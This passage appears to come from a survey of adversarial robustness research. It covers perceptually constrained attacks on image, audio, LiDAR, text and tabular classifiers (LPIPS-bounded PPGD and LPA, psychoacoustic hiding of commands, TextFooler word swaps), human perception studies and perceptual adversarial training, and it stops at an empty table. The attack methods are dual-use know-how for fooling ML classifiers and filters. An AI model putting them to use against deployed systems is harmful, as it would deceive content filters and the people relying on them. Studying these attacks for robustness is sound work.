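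Restricting an existing perturbation ball to high frequencies would shrink the set of allowed attacks and might remove the errors that matter most. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model change mainly the low frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports more generally that white-box attacks adapt to the frequencies the target model is sensitive to. An adversarially trained model could therefore look much more robust under a high-frequency attack than it is. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that low-frequency perturbations work especially well against defended models, but defend their choice of high-frequency ones by arguing that they are harder to see.

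Undefended models can be vulnerable to both low-frequency and high-frequency attacks. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) studied models that process images and text together. PGD with a budget of 8 succeeded on 79% of 400 samples when limited to low frequencies and on 82% when limited to high frequencies.

A newer method, Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), doesn't choose a band. As Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes it, Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda compute a perturbation from the model's gradients, convert it to frequencies, and shape it to follow the spectrum of the image under attack. To check the match they introduced a score called Frequency Cosine Similarity. If it follows the ordinary cosine formula, as the name suggests, it is

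$$\frac{p\cdot q}{\|p\|_2\,\|q\|_2},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the strengths of each frequency in the noise and in the image. A value of 1 means that the two spectra have the same shape.

IFAP reshapes the set of allowed perturbations to follow each image's spectrum. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so the noise should be concentrated there too, which is nearly the opposite of SSAH's aim. Doshisha University reports that the noise looks more natural than that of earlier methods and survives JPEG compression and blurring better. The added robustness makes sense because both operations mostly remove high frequencies.

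### Masking in sound

For sound, researchers can use an older and better-tested model of perception. A loud tone makes quieter tones near it in pitch inaudible and hides sounds just before and after it. MP3 encoders use this effect, called masking, to identify which parts of a recording they can drop. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used the same kind of model to hide commands in audio files.

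The hearing model computes a threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for each frequency band $k$ of the original recording, below which listeners can't hear an added sound. If $p_\delta(k)$ is the loudness of the perturbation in that band, an attack can minimise its usual loss plus a multiple of

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k)\big).$$

Suppose a loud note raises the hearing threshold in a neighbouring band to 40 decibels. A perturbation of 35 decibels in that band then incurs no penalty, and one of 45 decibels incurs a penalty of 5 before averaging. During a pause in the music, the threshold falls and the 35-decibel perturbation incurs a large penalty. Masking therefore allows larger perturbations during loud passages and almost none in silence, whereas a norm would permit the same change everywhere.

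According to *Disappeared Command* (2022), changing a transcription takes a much larger perturbation than changing an image label, so perturbations made with methods carried over from images are often audible. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) used auditory masking to hide its perturbations, and made a speech recogniser transcribe any full sentence the attacker chose, with 100% success. A separate set of examples, designed to survive playback, worked in simulated rooms but not fully over the air.

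Most audio attacks first find a perturbation that works and then make it quieter. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) instead includes the hearing model and simulated room echoes from the start. Attacks on loan records involve the same choice between repairing a result at the end and enforcing the rules during the search.

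### LPIPS

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares the internal activations of a neural network on two images. At each layer, a convolutional network produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. LPIPS rescales every such list to length one. It then divides each layer by the square root of its width times its height, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins all the layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is

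$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

If the two channels at one position change from (3, 4) to (6, 8), both pairs become (0.6, 0.8) after rescaling, and the distance is zero. A change from (3, 4) to (4, 3) gives (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.28 away from (0.6, 0.8). In a layer of ten by ten positions, this change contributes 0.028 if it happens at one position and 0.28 if it happens at all of them. The original LPIPS also weights the channels using human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out to avoid needing those judgements.

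"Perceptual Adversarial Robustness: Defense Against Unseen Threat Models" measured five kinds of attack: two bounded by norms, one spatial, one that changes colours, and one that alters the JPEG encoding. Attacks that were about equally visible had very different norms but similar LPIPS distances. A single LPIPS bound can therefore cover all five, whereas a norm ball would have to be enormous to do the same. On ImageNet-100, nearly every photograph that was vulnerable to the $\ell_2$ or the spatial attack was also vulnerable to an attack within the LPIPS bound.

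In practice, LPIPS enlarges the set of allowed perturbations, which lowers robustness scores. A model trained against $\ell_2$ attacks kept 41.0% accuracy under them and 0.5% under the strongest LPIPS attack. Domain constraints raise robustness scores.

### Two ways to enforce an LPIPS bound

An attack can enforce an $\ell_\infty$ bound by clipping. An LPIPS bound is harder to enforce because it applies to the output of a neural network, and the images that satisfy it form an irregular, nonconvex region. No simple formula gives the best step within this region, or the nearest point in it when a step lands outside. Laidlaw and colleagues developed two attacks that work around this problem.

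Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) keeps the structure of PGD. For a small step $\delta$, the change in $\phi$ is approximately $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of $\phi$ with respect to the pixels. If $\nabla$ is the gradient of the attack's loss, the best step of perceptual size $\eta$ solves

$$\max_\delta\; \nabla^{\top}\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|J\delta\|_2\le\eta.$$

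At the solution, the gradient of the objective must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, so $J^{\top}J\delta$ is proportional to $\nabla$. Scaling the result to the permitted size gives

$$\delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^{\top}J)^{-1}\nabla}{\|(J^{+})^{\top}\nabla\|_2},$$

where $J^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$, a generalised inverse for matrices that have no ordinary one. Imagine an image with two pixels that affect the loss equally, where a change to the second shifts the perceptual features ten times as much. An $\ell_2$ step would move both equally. PPGD moves the first pixel 100 times as far as the second.

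For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, $J^{\top}J$ would have about 23 billion entries, so PPGD never computes the full matrix. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying the matrix by a few vectors, and estimates part of each product by changing the image slightly and measuring the change in $\phi$. After the step, Newton's method moves the image back towards the bound, usually in two or three iterations. With five conjugate gradient iterations and three projection iterations, each step takes about 12 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with one of each for PGD.

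The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) turns the bound into a penalty. It maximises

$$\mathcal L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big),$$

so the penalty is zero inside the bound and grows steadily outside it. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.01. If the image ends up outside the bound, the attack multiplies the weight by ten and optimises again, for five rounds in all. It projects the final image if it is still outside. The constrained attack on loans by Nishad and colleagues also raised the pressure on broken limits, but it did so separately for each constraint.

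PPGD and LPA search the same set, but LPA is much better at finding adversarial examples in it. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both attacks on the ImageNet-100 model that best withstood LPA, one they had trained on perceptual attacks. The model's accuracy was 29.2% under PPGD and 2.4% under LPA. Evaluating the model with PPGD alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 26.8 percentage points.

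### Which network measures the distance

LPIPS needs a network to supply the activations. A self-bounded attack uses the network under attack, and an externally bounded attack uses a different one.

A self-bounded distance makes models hard to compare because each model's own activations determine which perturbations are allowed. If faint noise strongly changes a model's activations, the noisy image counts as far from the original and the bound excludes it. The model would then score well because its sensitivity to noise had shrunk the set of allowed perturbations. Retraining a model also changes this set, because it changes the activations used to compute the distance.

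Laidlaw and colleagues therefore evaluate all their models with a separate network, AlexNet, whose distances agreed best with human judgements in their tests. This gives every model the same set of allowed perturbations, but AlexNet's distances can still differ from human judgements. An attack that optimises against those distances may find images that are close to the original by AlexNet's measure but look clearly different to people.

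### Diffusion models instead of a pixel budget

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise a little at a time. An attacker can adjust the data at each step to make the target model more likely to err, and rely on the diffusion model to keep the result natural. This attack doesn't need an original input or a limit on how much the pixels can change.

*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) applies this to LiDAR, the laser scanners that measure distances around a self-driving car. Each scan is represented as an image of 64 by 1,024 pixels whose values are distances. A segmentation network labels each pixel as road, car, building and so on. The diffusion model does the reverse, generating a scan to match a map of labels.

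For the first half of its 50 steps the diffusion model runs undisturbed, so that the overall scene can form. After that, each step ends with

$$z_{t-1}=z^{\text{ddim}}_{t-1}+s\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2},$$

where $z$ is a compressed version of the scan, $z^{\text{ddim}}$ is the result of the ordinary denoising step, $g_t$ is the gradient of the segmentation loss, and $s$ sets the strength of the push. A second run from the same noise without the push provides the unattacked scan for comparison.

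The table compares this attack with SegPGD, a version of PGD for segmentation with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The drops are in a standard score for the overlap between predicted and correct regions. The last column shows a version of FID for LiDAR images, measured against real scans, where lower scores mean more realistic images.

| Attack | Drop on the attacked network | Drop on a second network | Distance from real scans |
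|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
| Diffusion, $s=3$ | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| Diffusion, $s=6$ | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Diffusion, $s=10$ | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, $\varepsilon=0.004$ | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, $\varepsilon=0.016$ | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

Bouras and colleagues emphasise that the diffusion attack at $s=6$ transfers to the second network much better than SegPGD with the smallest budget. But SegPGD with a budget of 0.016 does more damage to both networks than any diffusion setting, and its scans are more realistic than those at $s=6$. They also criticise norm-bounded attacks for visible noise, but that noise appears in an example with a budget of 0.120, more than seven times 0.016.

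The attacked network also did badly before the attack, scoring only 9.19 out of 100 on generated scans, so the 46.8% drop took its score to about 4.9. The network was trained on real scans, and its low initial score suggests that switching to generated ones causes errors even without an attack.

This method replaces the norm ball with a very different set. The largest change to a pixel at $s=6$ was 1.98, about 16 times that of the strongest SegPGD attack, yet the set excludes ordinary small noise around a real scan because the diffusion model would not produce it. The correct answer is also harder to determine without an original input. Bouras and colleagues use the label map they gave the diffusion model, but the push may change the scene so much that the map no longer fits, and a segmentation network that disagreed with the map could then be right.

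An attack called DiffAttack alters an existing photograph, so the result can be compared with the original. Bouras and colleagues describe this approach as converting the photograph into the diffusion model's internal variables and optimising those. In *DASH*, Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) tested DiffAttack against an adversarially trained model on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It succeeded on 92.5% of images, with an average SSIM, a measure of closeness to the original, of 0.89. AutoAttack, which uses norms, succeeded on 94.9% with an SSIM of 0.93, and its FID, for which lower is better, was about half as high. The SSIM comparison may be unfair to DiffAttack, because an image can look natural without being close to the original, but this objection applies less to FID.

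### Combining norm-based attacks with a perceptual loss

Nafi and colleagues go back to norm-based attacks and combine them. DASH runs ten of them, including PGD and C&W, on the same image and takes a weighted average of the results. In stage $j$, with $x^{(j,i)}$ as the output of attack $i$, it computes

$$x^{(j)}=\sum_i w_{j,i}\,x^{(j,i)},\qquad w_{j,i}=\frac{e^{\alpha_{j,i}}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_{j,k}}},$$

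and passes $x^{(j)}$ on to the next stage. An average of images that each fool a model need not fool it, so DASH learns the numbers $\alpha$ by minimising

$$1.3\,f_y(x_a)+\big(1-\text{SSIM}(x,x_a)\big),$$

where $x_a$ is the final image and $f_y(x_a)$ is the model's confidence in the correct label.

On one adversarially trained model for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, DASH and a carefully tuned C&W attack both succeeded on every image with an SSIM of 0.944, and C&W had the better FID (32 against 41). DASH did better when a defence used a neural network to remove perturbations before classification, succeeding on 99.6% of images against 57.7% for C&W. Nafi and colleagues attribute this gap to the attacks' different losses. C&W stops lowering the model's confidence in the correct answer once the label changes, while DASH continues.

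DASH has no fixed perturbation set, because it uses SSIM only as a penalty. Its $\ell_\infty$ attacks can change each pixel by up to 7 on the 0–255 scale. If each stage measures that limit from the image it receives, as the description suggests, three stages could change a pixel by up to 21, well beyond the original limit.

Averaged across the tests with and without image cleaning, the attack succeeded on 51.9% of images with one stage and 99.5% with two. Nafi and colleagues suggest that the second stage helps the search escape poor local optima. But SSIM also fell, from 0.985 to 0.946, so some of the gain may come from larger changes to the image. Comparing one and two stages at the same SSIM would show how much of the gain comes from those changes.

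## Whether people judge constrained examples as intended

SSIM, LPIPS and colour difference only approximate what people notice. Like a badly specified list of domain constraints, they can make a model look too robust by excluding attacks that would have worked, or too weak by allowing changes that people see at once. Researchers have shown altered inputs to people to find out how often each error happens.

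### Images shown for one second

Laidlaw and colleagues ran such a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw a photograph and an adversarial version of it in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. They then said whether the two images were the same or different. The adversarial versions came from seven attacks at three strengths each. Five were the norm-bounded, spatial, colour and JPEG attacks, and two were PPGD and LPA, which search within an LPIPS bound. The study collected about 14,000 answers, five for each of 2,800 pairs.

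An attack's perceptibility is the share of its pairs that participants called different. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so a perceptibility near 4% means people saw practically no difference. LPIPS computed with AlexNet correlated with perceptibility at r = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. Even an untrained network gave a better correlation than the $\ell_2$ norm. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the participants' answers to choose bounds at which different attacks are about equally visible, so that the attacks' success rates can be compared.

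The 0.94 correlation compares averages, one per attack and strength, and does not measure the relation between LPIPS and perceptibility within each attack. Suppose one attack's images have an average LPIPS of 0.3 and people notice 20% of them, while another's have an average of 0.6 and people notice 60%. Those averages rise together even if, within each attack, people notice mainly the images with the lower LPIPS. An LPIPS bound applies to every image separately, so its accuracy depends on the relation within attacks. Five answers per pair are also too few to estimate a single image's perceptibility precisely, because they only allow steps of 20 percentage points. The images and answers are public, so others could at least check the relation across all pairs.

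Participants could compare each image with the original, which the victim of a real attack rarely has, and this made changes easier to notice. But they saw each image for only a second, and someone who looked longer might find more.

Laidlaw and colleagues credit an earlier perceptual study, by Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter in 2018, with showing that norm balls are a poor approximation of what people fail to notice. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, illustrates this with an attack that changes an image until people can't recognise it while the model keeps its correct label. On CIFAR-10, a second network still recognised 48.5% of the images altered this way, but only about 15% of images with random noise of the same $\ell_2$ norm. A pilot with five people confirmed that they did worse than the model on the altered images, but it was too small to compare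 the two kinds of noise for human viewers.

### How TextFooler chooses its words

Text has no equivalent of an invisible change, because anyone can read a replaced word. Attacks on text therefore try to preserve meaning and grammar, using computed similarity scores to enforce this. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced one widely studied attack, TextFooler, in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. The attacker needs only the model's confidence scores.

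The attack first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word $w$ from the text $X$ in turn and records how much the model's confidence $F_Y$ in the correct label $Y$ drops:

$$I_w = F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{\setminus w}).$$

If deleting a word changes the label, the word's score also includes the gain in confidence in the new label. TextFooler ignores words such as "the" and starts with the most important of the rest. It looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms in a word embedding, which represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and places synonyms close together. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

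TextFooler then discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that turns sentences into lists of numbers. If any remaining candidate changes the model's label, the attack picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar. Otherwise it picks the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. The paper's pseudocode compares each new sentence with the version altered so far, but in its text the comparison is with the original. If the pseudocode is right, small changes in meaning can add up over successive swaps.

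TextFooler reduced the accuracy of the language model BERT on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing about one word in six. Jin and colleagues asked two native speakers to judge 100 sentences per task, and report that the altered texts kept their label, meaning and grammar.

### Tightening the constraints until people agree

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) suspected that such favourable verdicts came from the wording of the question. People tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Morris and colleagues instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful examples per attack and dataset, and proposed 4 as the minimum acceptable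 average.

TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an older genetic attack averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". The model then labelled the review negative, and a person might well do the same.

Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds at which people agreed that meaning was preserved. Based on ratings of word pairs, they set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. They report that TextFooler had required 0.5, while Jin and colleagues report 0.7. For whole sentences, Morris and colleagues generated examples at five thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99, had people rate 100 from each, and chose 0.98. They also added a grammar checker. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, searches the same way as TextFooler but under these stricter constraints.

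| Texts | Meaning preserved (1–5), before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The models were not retrained between the two attacks, so success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points because the attack had fewer texts to choose from. Most of the drop came from the limit on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed that limit and kept the others, success rose to between 53% and 87%.

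The drop could also have come from a search that worked poorly under the stricter constraints, as C-PGD did on botnet data. Morris and colleagues tested this by running a genetic search under the same constraints on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. It made about 160 times as many queries to the model as the original search, but its success rate was only slightly higher, at 12.0% compared with 10.6%. A poor search is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop, at least for attacks that swap single words. An attack that rewrites whole sentences could still find errors that neither search could reach.

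The new thresholds match human judgement only on average. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) points out that the thresholds exclude swaps that people accept despite a lower similarity score. The 10.6% therefore leaves out some real errors. It probably also includes some false ones, because people could have rated some texts much lower than the 4.18 average.

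A strict threshold on sentence similarity can let through worse word swaps than a loose one. Hauser and colleagues compared BERT-Attack and BAE, two attacks that use a language model to suggest words that fit a gap in the text. BERT-Attack required a sentence similarity of only 0.2, while BAE required 0.936. On news texts, BERT-Attack succeeded 79.4% of the time and BAE 14.3%, so the model looks far more robust under the stricter constraint. But when people rated how well 100 swaps from each attack preserved meaning in context, on a scale from 1 to 7, BERT-Attack averaged 2.55 and BAE 1.85. Swapping "good" for "bad", which fits the same gap, may barely change a whole sentence's similarity score. When the researchers also required a word similarity of 0.5, the success rates fell to 20.7% for BERT-Attack and 0.3% for BAE.

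### The same meaning or the same label

Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT do not preserve the meaning of the text. From ratings of single swaps, they estimated how often every swap in a text would be acceptable. If a share $p$ of swaps is acceptable, the chance that all $i$ swaps in a text are acceptable is roughly $p^i$. For TextFooler, 24% of swaps had an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree"), so the chance is 24% for a text with one swap, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. Weighting these by how many swaps the attack usually makes gives about a 4% chance that every swap in a text is acceptable.

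The calculation treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too high, because people probably judge several changes together more harshly than each one alone. The estimate could also be too low, because some texts contain more words with good synonyms than others, so acceptable swaps may cluster in those texts. In the extreme case, where 24% of texts have only acceptable swaps and the rest have none, 24% of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed.

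A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), used a different standard. It asked 378 people about short reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Each participant first saw five altered and five original reviews, mixed together. They labelled each one positive or negative, rated how clear it was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw altered reviews next to the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved. The table gives the results for five of the attacks.

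| Attack | Labelled correctly by people | Called computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Original reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

People correctly labelled 71.9% of the reviews altered by the nine attacks. They also mislabelled 11.2% of the original reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the 28.1% error rate. Dyrmishi and colleagues, however, conclude that people would put the full 28.1% in a different class. For BAE, the worst attack, people chose the correct one of two labels only slightly more often than they would by guessing.

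TextFooler's result is close to that of the original reviews, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant difference. The estimate that about 4% of its attacks are valid may be compatible with this, because the two studies asked about different things. In one of TextFooler's changes, "great character interaction" became "gargantuan character interaction". The new phrase is odd and means something different, but few readers would call it criticism. A model that classifies it as negative has made a real error, because robust accuracy depends on whether the correct label stayed the same. By that standard, most of TextFooler's successes on reviews count, and requiring the same meaning excludes many real errors.

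Neither standard suits every attacker. Someone who wants a fake review to pass a filter and then persuade readers needs the text to look natural as well. Participants called 60.3% of altered reviews computer-altered, and when told how many words had changed, they found 52.4% of the changed words. These figures probably exaggerate what ordinary readers would notice, because participants knew that some texts were altered and were looking for the changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose examples evenly across different amounts of change, with up to 40% of the words replaced, so their sample may contain a larger share of heavily altered texts than the attacks usually produce.

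Attacks on text are usually limited by the number of words they replace, as attacks on images are limited by $\varepsilon$. In this study, the number of replaced words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the correct label, although texts with more replacements looked more suspicious. Limiting the number therefore doesn't ensure that the label stays correct, since replacing a single word can reverse a review's verdict.

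Dyrmishi and colleagues also report, to their surprise, that grammar mistakes did not make texts look altered, but their figures suggest the opposite. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected grammar rules. If "yes" and "no" in their results are the answers to that question, participants thought a computer had altered 44.6% of the grammatical texts and 73.0% of the ungrammatical ones.

Searching for inputs that change the model's label also favours invalid examples. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared word swaps made by people with those made by a genetic attack. Among attempts that failed to fool the model, 90% of the human examples and 98% of the machine examples preserved the sentiment. Among successful attempts, the figures were only 58% for humans and 86% for the machine. The model is more likely to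 change its label when the sentiment really has changed, so an attack that keeps only its successes keeps a larger share of invalid examples. When participants had to preserve both sentiment and naturalness, their success rate dropped to 49%.

### Measures for tables

An attacker who alters a loan record may also have to fool a loan officer who checks applications by hand. Researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring how noticeable such changes are. Simonetto and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had compared these formulas with human assessments or with one another, and they used the $\ell_2$ norm instead.

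A benchmark published in November 2025 compares attacks on several measures but still relies on computed ones. He, Ouyang and colleagues, in *TabAttackBench*, ran five attacks against four kinds of model on 11 datasets and scored the results in four ways. Proximity is the $\ell_2$ distance from the original record, and sparsity is the share of features that changed. Deviation is the share of altered records that count as outliers, given how the features usually vary together. Sensitivity adds up the changes to numerical features after dividing each by that feature's standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

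$$\sum_j \frac{|\tilde x_j-x_j|}{\sigma_j}.$$

A \$1,000 change to a loan therefore counts as small if loans typically differ by \$8,000, and large if they differ by \$500. Attacks bounded by $\ell_\infty$ succeeded more often than those bounded by $\ell_2$, which made subtler changes.

He and colleagues base the measures on their own earlier formal framework and do not list a human study among the benchmark's contributions. Their opening example shows why one would help. The amount on a German credit application rises from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, the term goes from 24 to 31.3 months, and the applicant's age drops from 64 to 58.6. They call these changes minor yet realistic. A loan officer who had seen the original would notice that the amount had almost doubled, and even one who hadn't might wonder about a term of 31.3 months.

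The benchmark also combines the four measures into their harmonic mean, which can hide large changes. Each measure rises as a record changes more, but the harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest value. If three measures are 0.9 and the fourth is 0.05, the mean is 0.17. An attack that makes an enormous change to very few features could look subtle by this score. Whether people would notice it depends on which features changed and who reads the record.

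Testing tabular measures on people would need a different design from the image study. A loan officer sees an application without the original to compare it to, so the relevant judgement is whether the record looks plausible. Making that judgement requires experts, who are harder to recruit than the people who compared photographs.

### Attacks on the distance itself

A measure that works on existing attacks may fail once an attacker accounts for it. One detector measures how unusual an image's internal features are. Borji found that it caught every unrecognisable image that the model still labelled correctly, but an attack designed to evade the detector got past it and fooled the model just as often as before.

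LPIPS has a similar weakness, because it relies on a neural network that an attacker can fool. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for changes that shift the network's features as far as possible while altering no pixel by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 on the 0–255 scale. The LPIPS distance rose above 0.5 on nearly every test photograph from ImageNet-100. Ghazanfari and colleagues, citing Laidlaw and colleagues, treat 0.5 as the level at which people can see a difference, yet they consider these changes nearly imperceptible because the pixel limit is so small. Their reasoning assumes that the pixel norm reflects perception, which is the assumption LPIPS was meant to replace.

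If the changes are as faint as they look, an LPIPS bound excludes some invisible attacks and makes models seem more robust than they are. The experiment doesn't test for the opposite error, a clearly visible change with a small LPIPS distance, which an attack within an LPIPS bound might exploit. The study with one-second images is somewhat reassuring on this point, because the correlation held with PPGD and LPA images in the sample, though only for averages at three strengths.

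Ghazanfari and colleagues tried to fix the metric with adversarial training. They used a dataset called BAPPS, in which people judged which of two distorted images was closer to a reference image. Like the original LPIPS, R-LPIPS learns its channel weights from these judgements, but an attack alters one of the distorted images during training. The table shows how well each metric agreed with people on two kinds of distortion, before and after an attack that changed each pixel of one image by up to 8. Higher scores mean better agreement.

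| Distortion | LPIPS | R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Made by neural networks | 83.5 → 70.0 | 83.0 → 75.2 |
| Changes of colour | 65.5 → 58.7 | 65.6 → 58.0 |

The repair recovered less than half of the loss on the first kind and none on the second. R-LPIPS did better on the photographs from ImageNet-100. It assigned small distances to the images that had fooled LPIPS, and its distances stayed far below 0.5 even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself.

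Ghazanfari and colleagues then attacked classifiers that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist perceptual attacks. Under LPA, one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.8% with an LPIPS bound of 0.5 and 0.2% with an R-LPIPS bound of 0.5. Under PPGD, the same change of metric lowered its accuracy from 26.6% to 4.3%. They conclude that the new attacks are stronger. But R-LPIPS can assign much smaller distances than LPIPS to the same changes, so a bound of 0.5 may allow larger changes. They judged from example images that the changes were still invisible. A fairer comparison would set both bounds where people notice equally many changes, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for their seven attacks.

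Adversarial training gives no guarantee that another attack won't fool the metric. One can instead build the network so that its features never move further than the pixels do:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le\|x-x'\|_2.$$

LipSim, a metric that Ghazanfari and others proposed later in 2023, follows this approach, so a small change to the pixels can never produce a large distance. This rules out the kind of attack that fooled LPIPS. But the inequality sets no lower limit, so a change that everyone can see may still have a distance close to zero.

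## Whether training against perceptual attacks gives general robustness

A model trained against one kind of perturbation often fails against another. For example, one ImageNet-100 classifier withstood many $\ell_\infty$ attacks but almost none that slightly bent the image. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) argue that attackers will adapt and won't keep to small norm-bounded changes. They built ImageNet-UA, a test suite with four new attacks, to measure robustness to attacks not used in training. Defences at the time did little against these attacks.

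A defender can train on several kinds of attack at once, but only on kinds that are already known. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training on the perceptual set instead. If one LPIPS bound contains nearly every change that people would miss, a model that withstands everything within that bound should also withstand new invisible attacks.

### How perceptual adversarial training works

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is adversarial training with an LPIPS bound $\varepsilon$ instead of a norm ball. The self-bounded version measures distance with the network being trained, and the AlexNet-bounded version uses a separate, pretrained AlexNet.

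The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) is too slow to run on every training batch because it repeats its search with five penalty weights. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train with Fast-LPA, which makes a single pass of $T=10$ steps. At step $t$, it uses

$$\lambda_t=10^{t/T},\qquad \eta_t=\varepsilon\cdot 10^{-t/T},$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the penalty weight for exceeding the bound and $\eta_t$ is the perceptual length of the step. By the last step, the penalty is about eight times heavier than at the first, and the step is about an eighth as long.

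To take a step of the right perceptual length, Fast-LPA scales the gradient to length one, tries a move of 0.1 in that direction, and measures how much the LPIPS distance changes. If the trial move produces a distance of 0.02, the distance grows by about 0.2 per unit of movement, so a perceptual step of 0.05 requires a move of 0.25. In the self-bounded version, ten steps take 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with ten of each for PGD. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and five days on four GPUs for ImageNet-100.

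Fast-LPA also leaves out the final projection, so some of its images fall outside the bound. Those images couldn't count in an evaluation, but they are still usable for training.

### Accuracy on attacks left out of training

Laidlaw and colleagues judge a model mainly by its union accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under every attack in a set. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 in per cent. "Spatial" attacks bend the image slightly, and "colour" attacks shift its colours.

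| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | JPEG | Spatial | Colour | Union of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ attacks | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

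Self-bounded PAT more than doubled the union accuracy of $\ell_2$ training without using any of the five attacks. A model trained on all five, with one picked at random for each update, reached a union accuracy of only 0.9%.

The improvement over $\ell_2$ training comes entirely from the spatial and colour attacks. On the other three, AlexNet-bounded PAT and $\ell_2$ training are within a percentage point of each other, and self-bounded PAT is slightly worse.

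Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack. Self-bounded PAT comes close to that limit, with a union accuracy of 32.5% and a lowest single-attack accuracy of 37.7%, so the five attacks mostly cause errors on the same photographs. The gap is wider for the $\ell_2$ model, at 12.3% and 22.8%, because it classifies many photographs correctly under the spatial attack but gets them wrong under another attack.

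On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues left out the JPEG attack and used the other four. They also had enough compute there for a more demanding comparison, with a model trained on whichever of the four attacks raised its loss most.

| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | Spatial | Colour | Union of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
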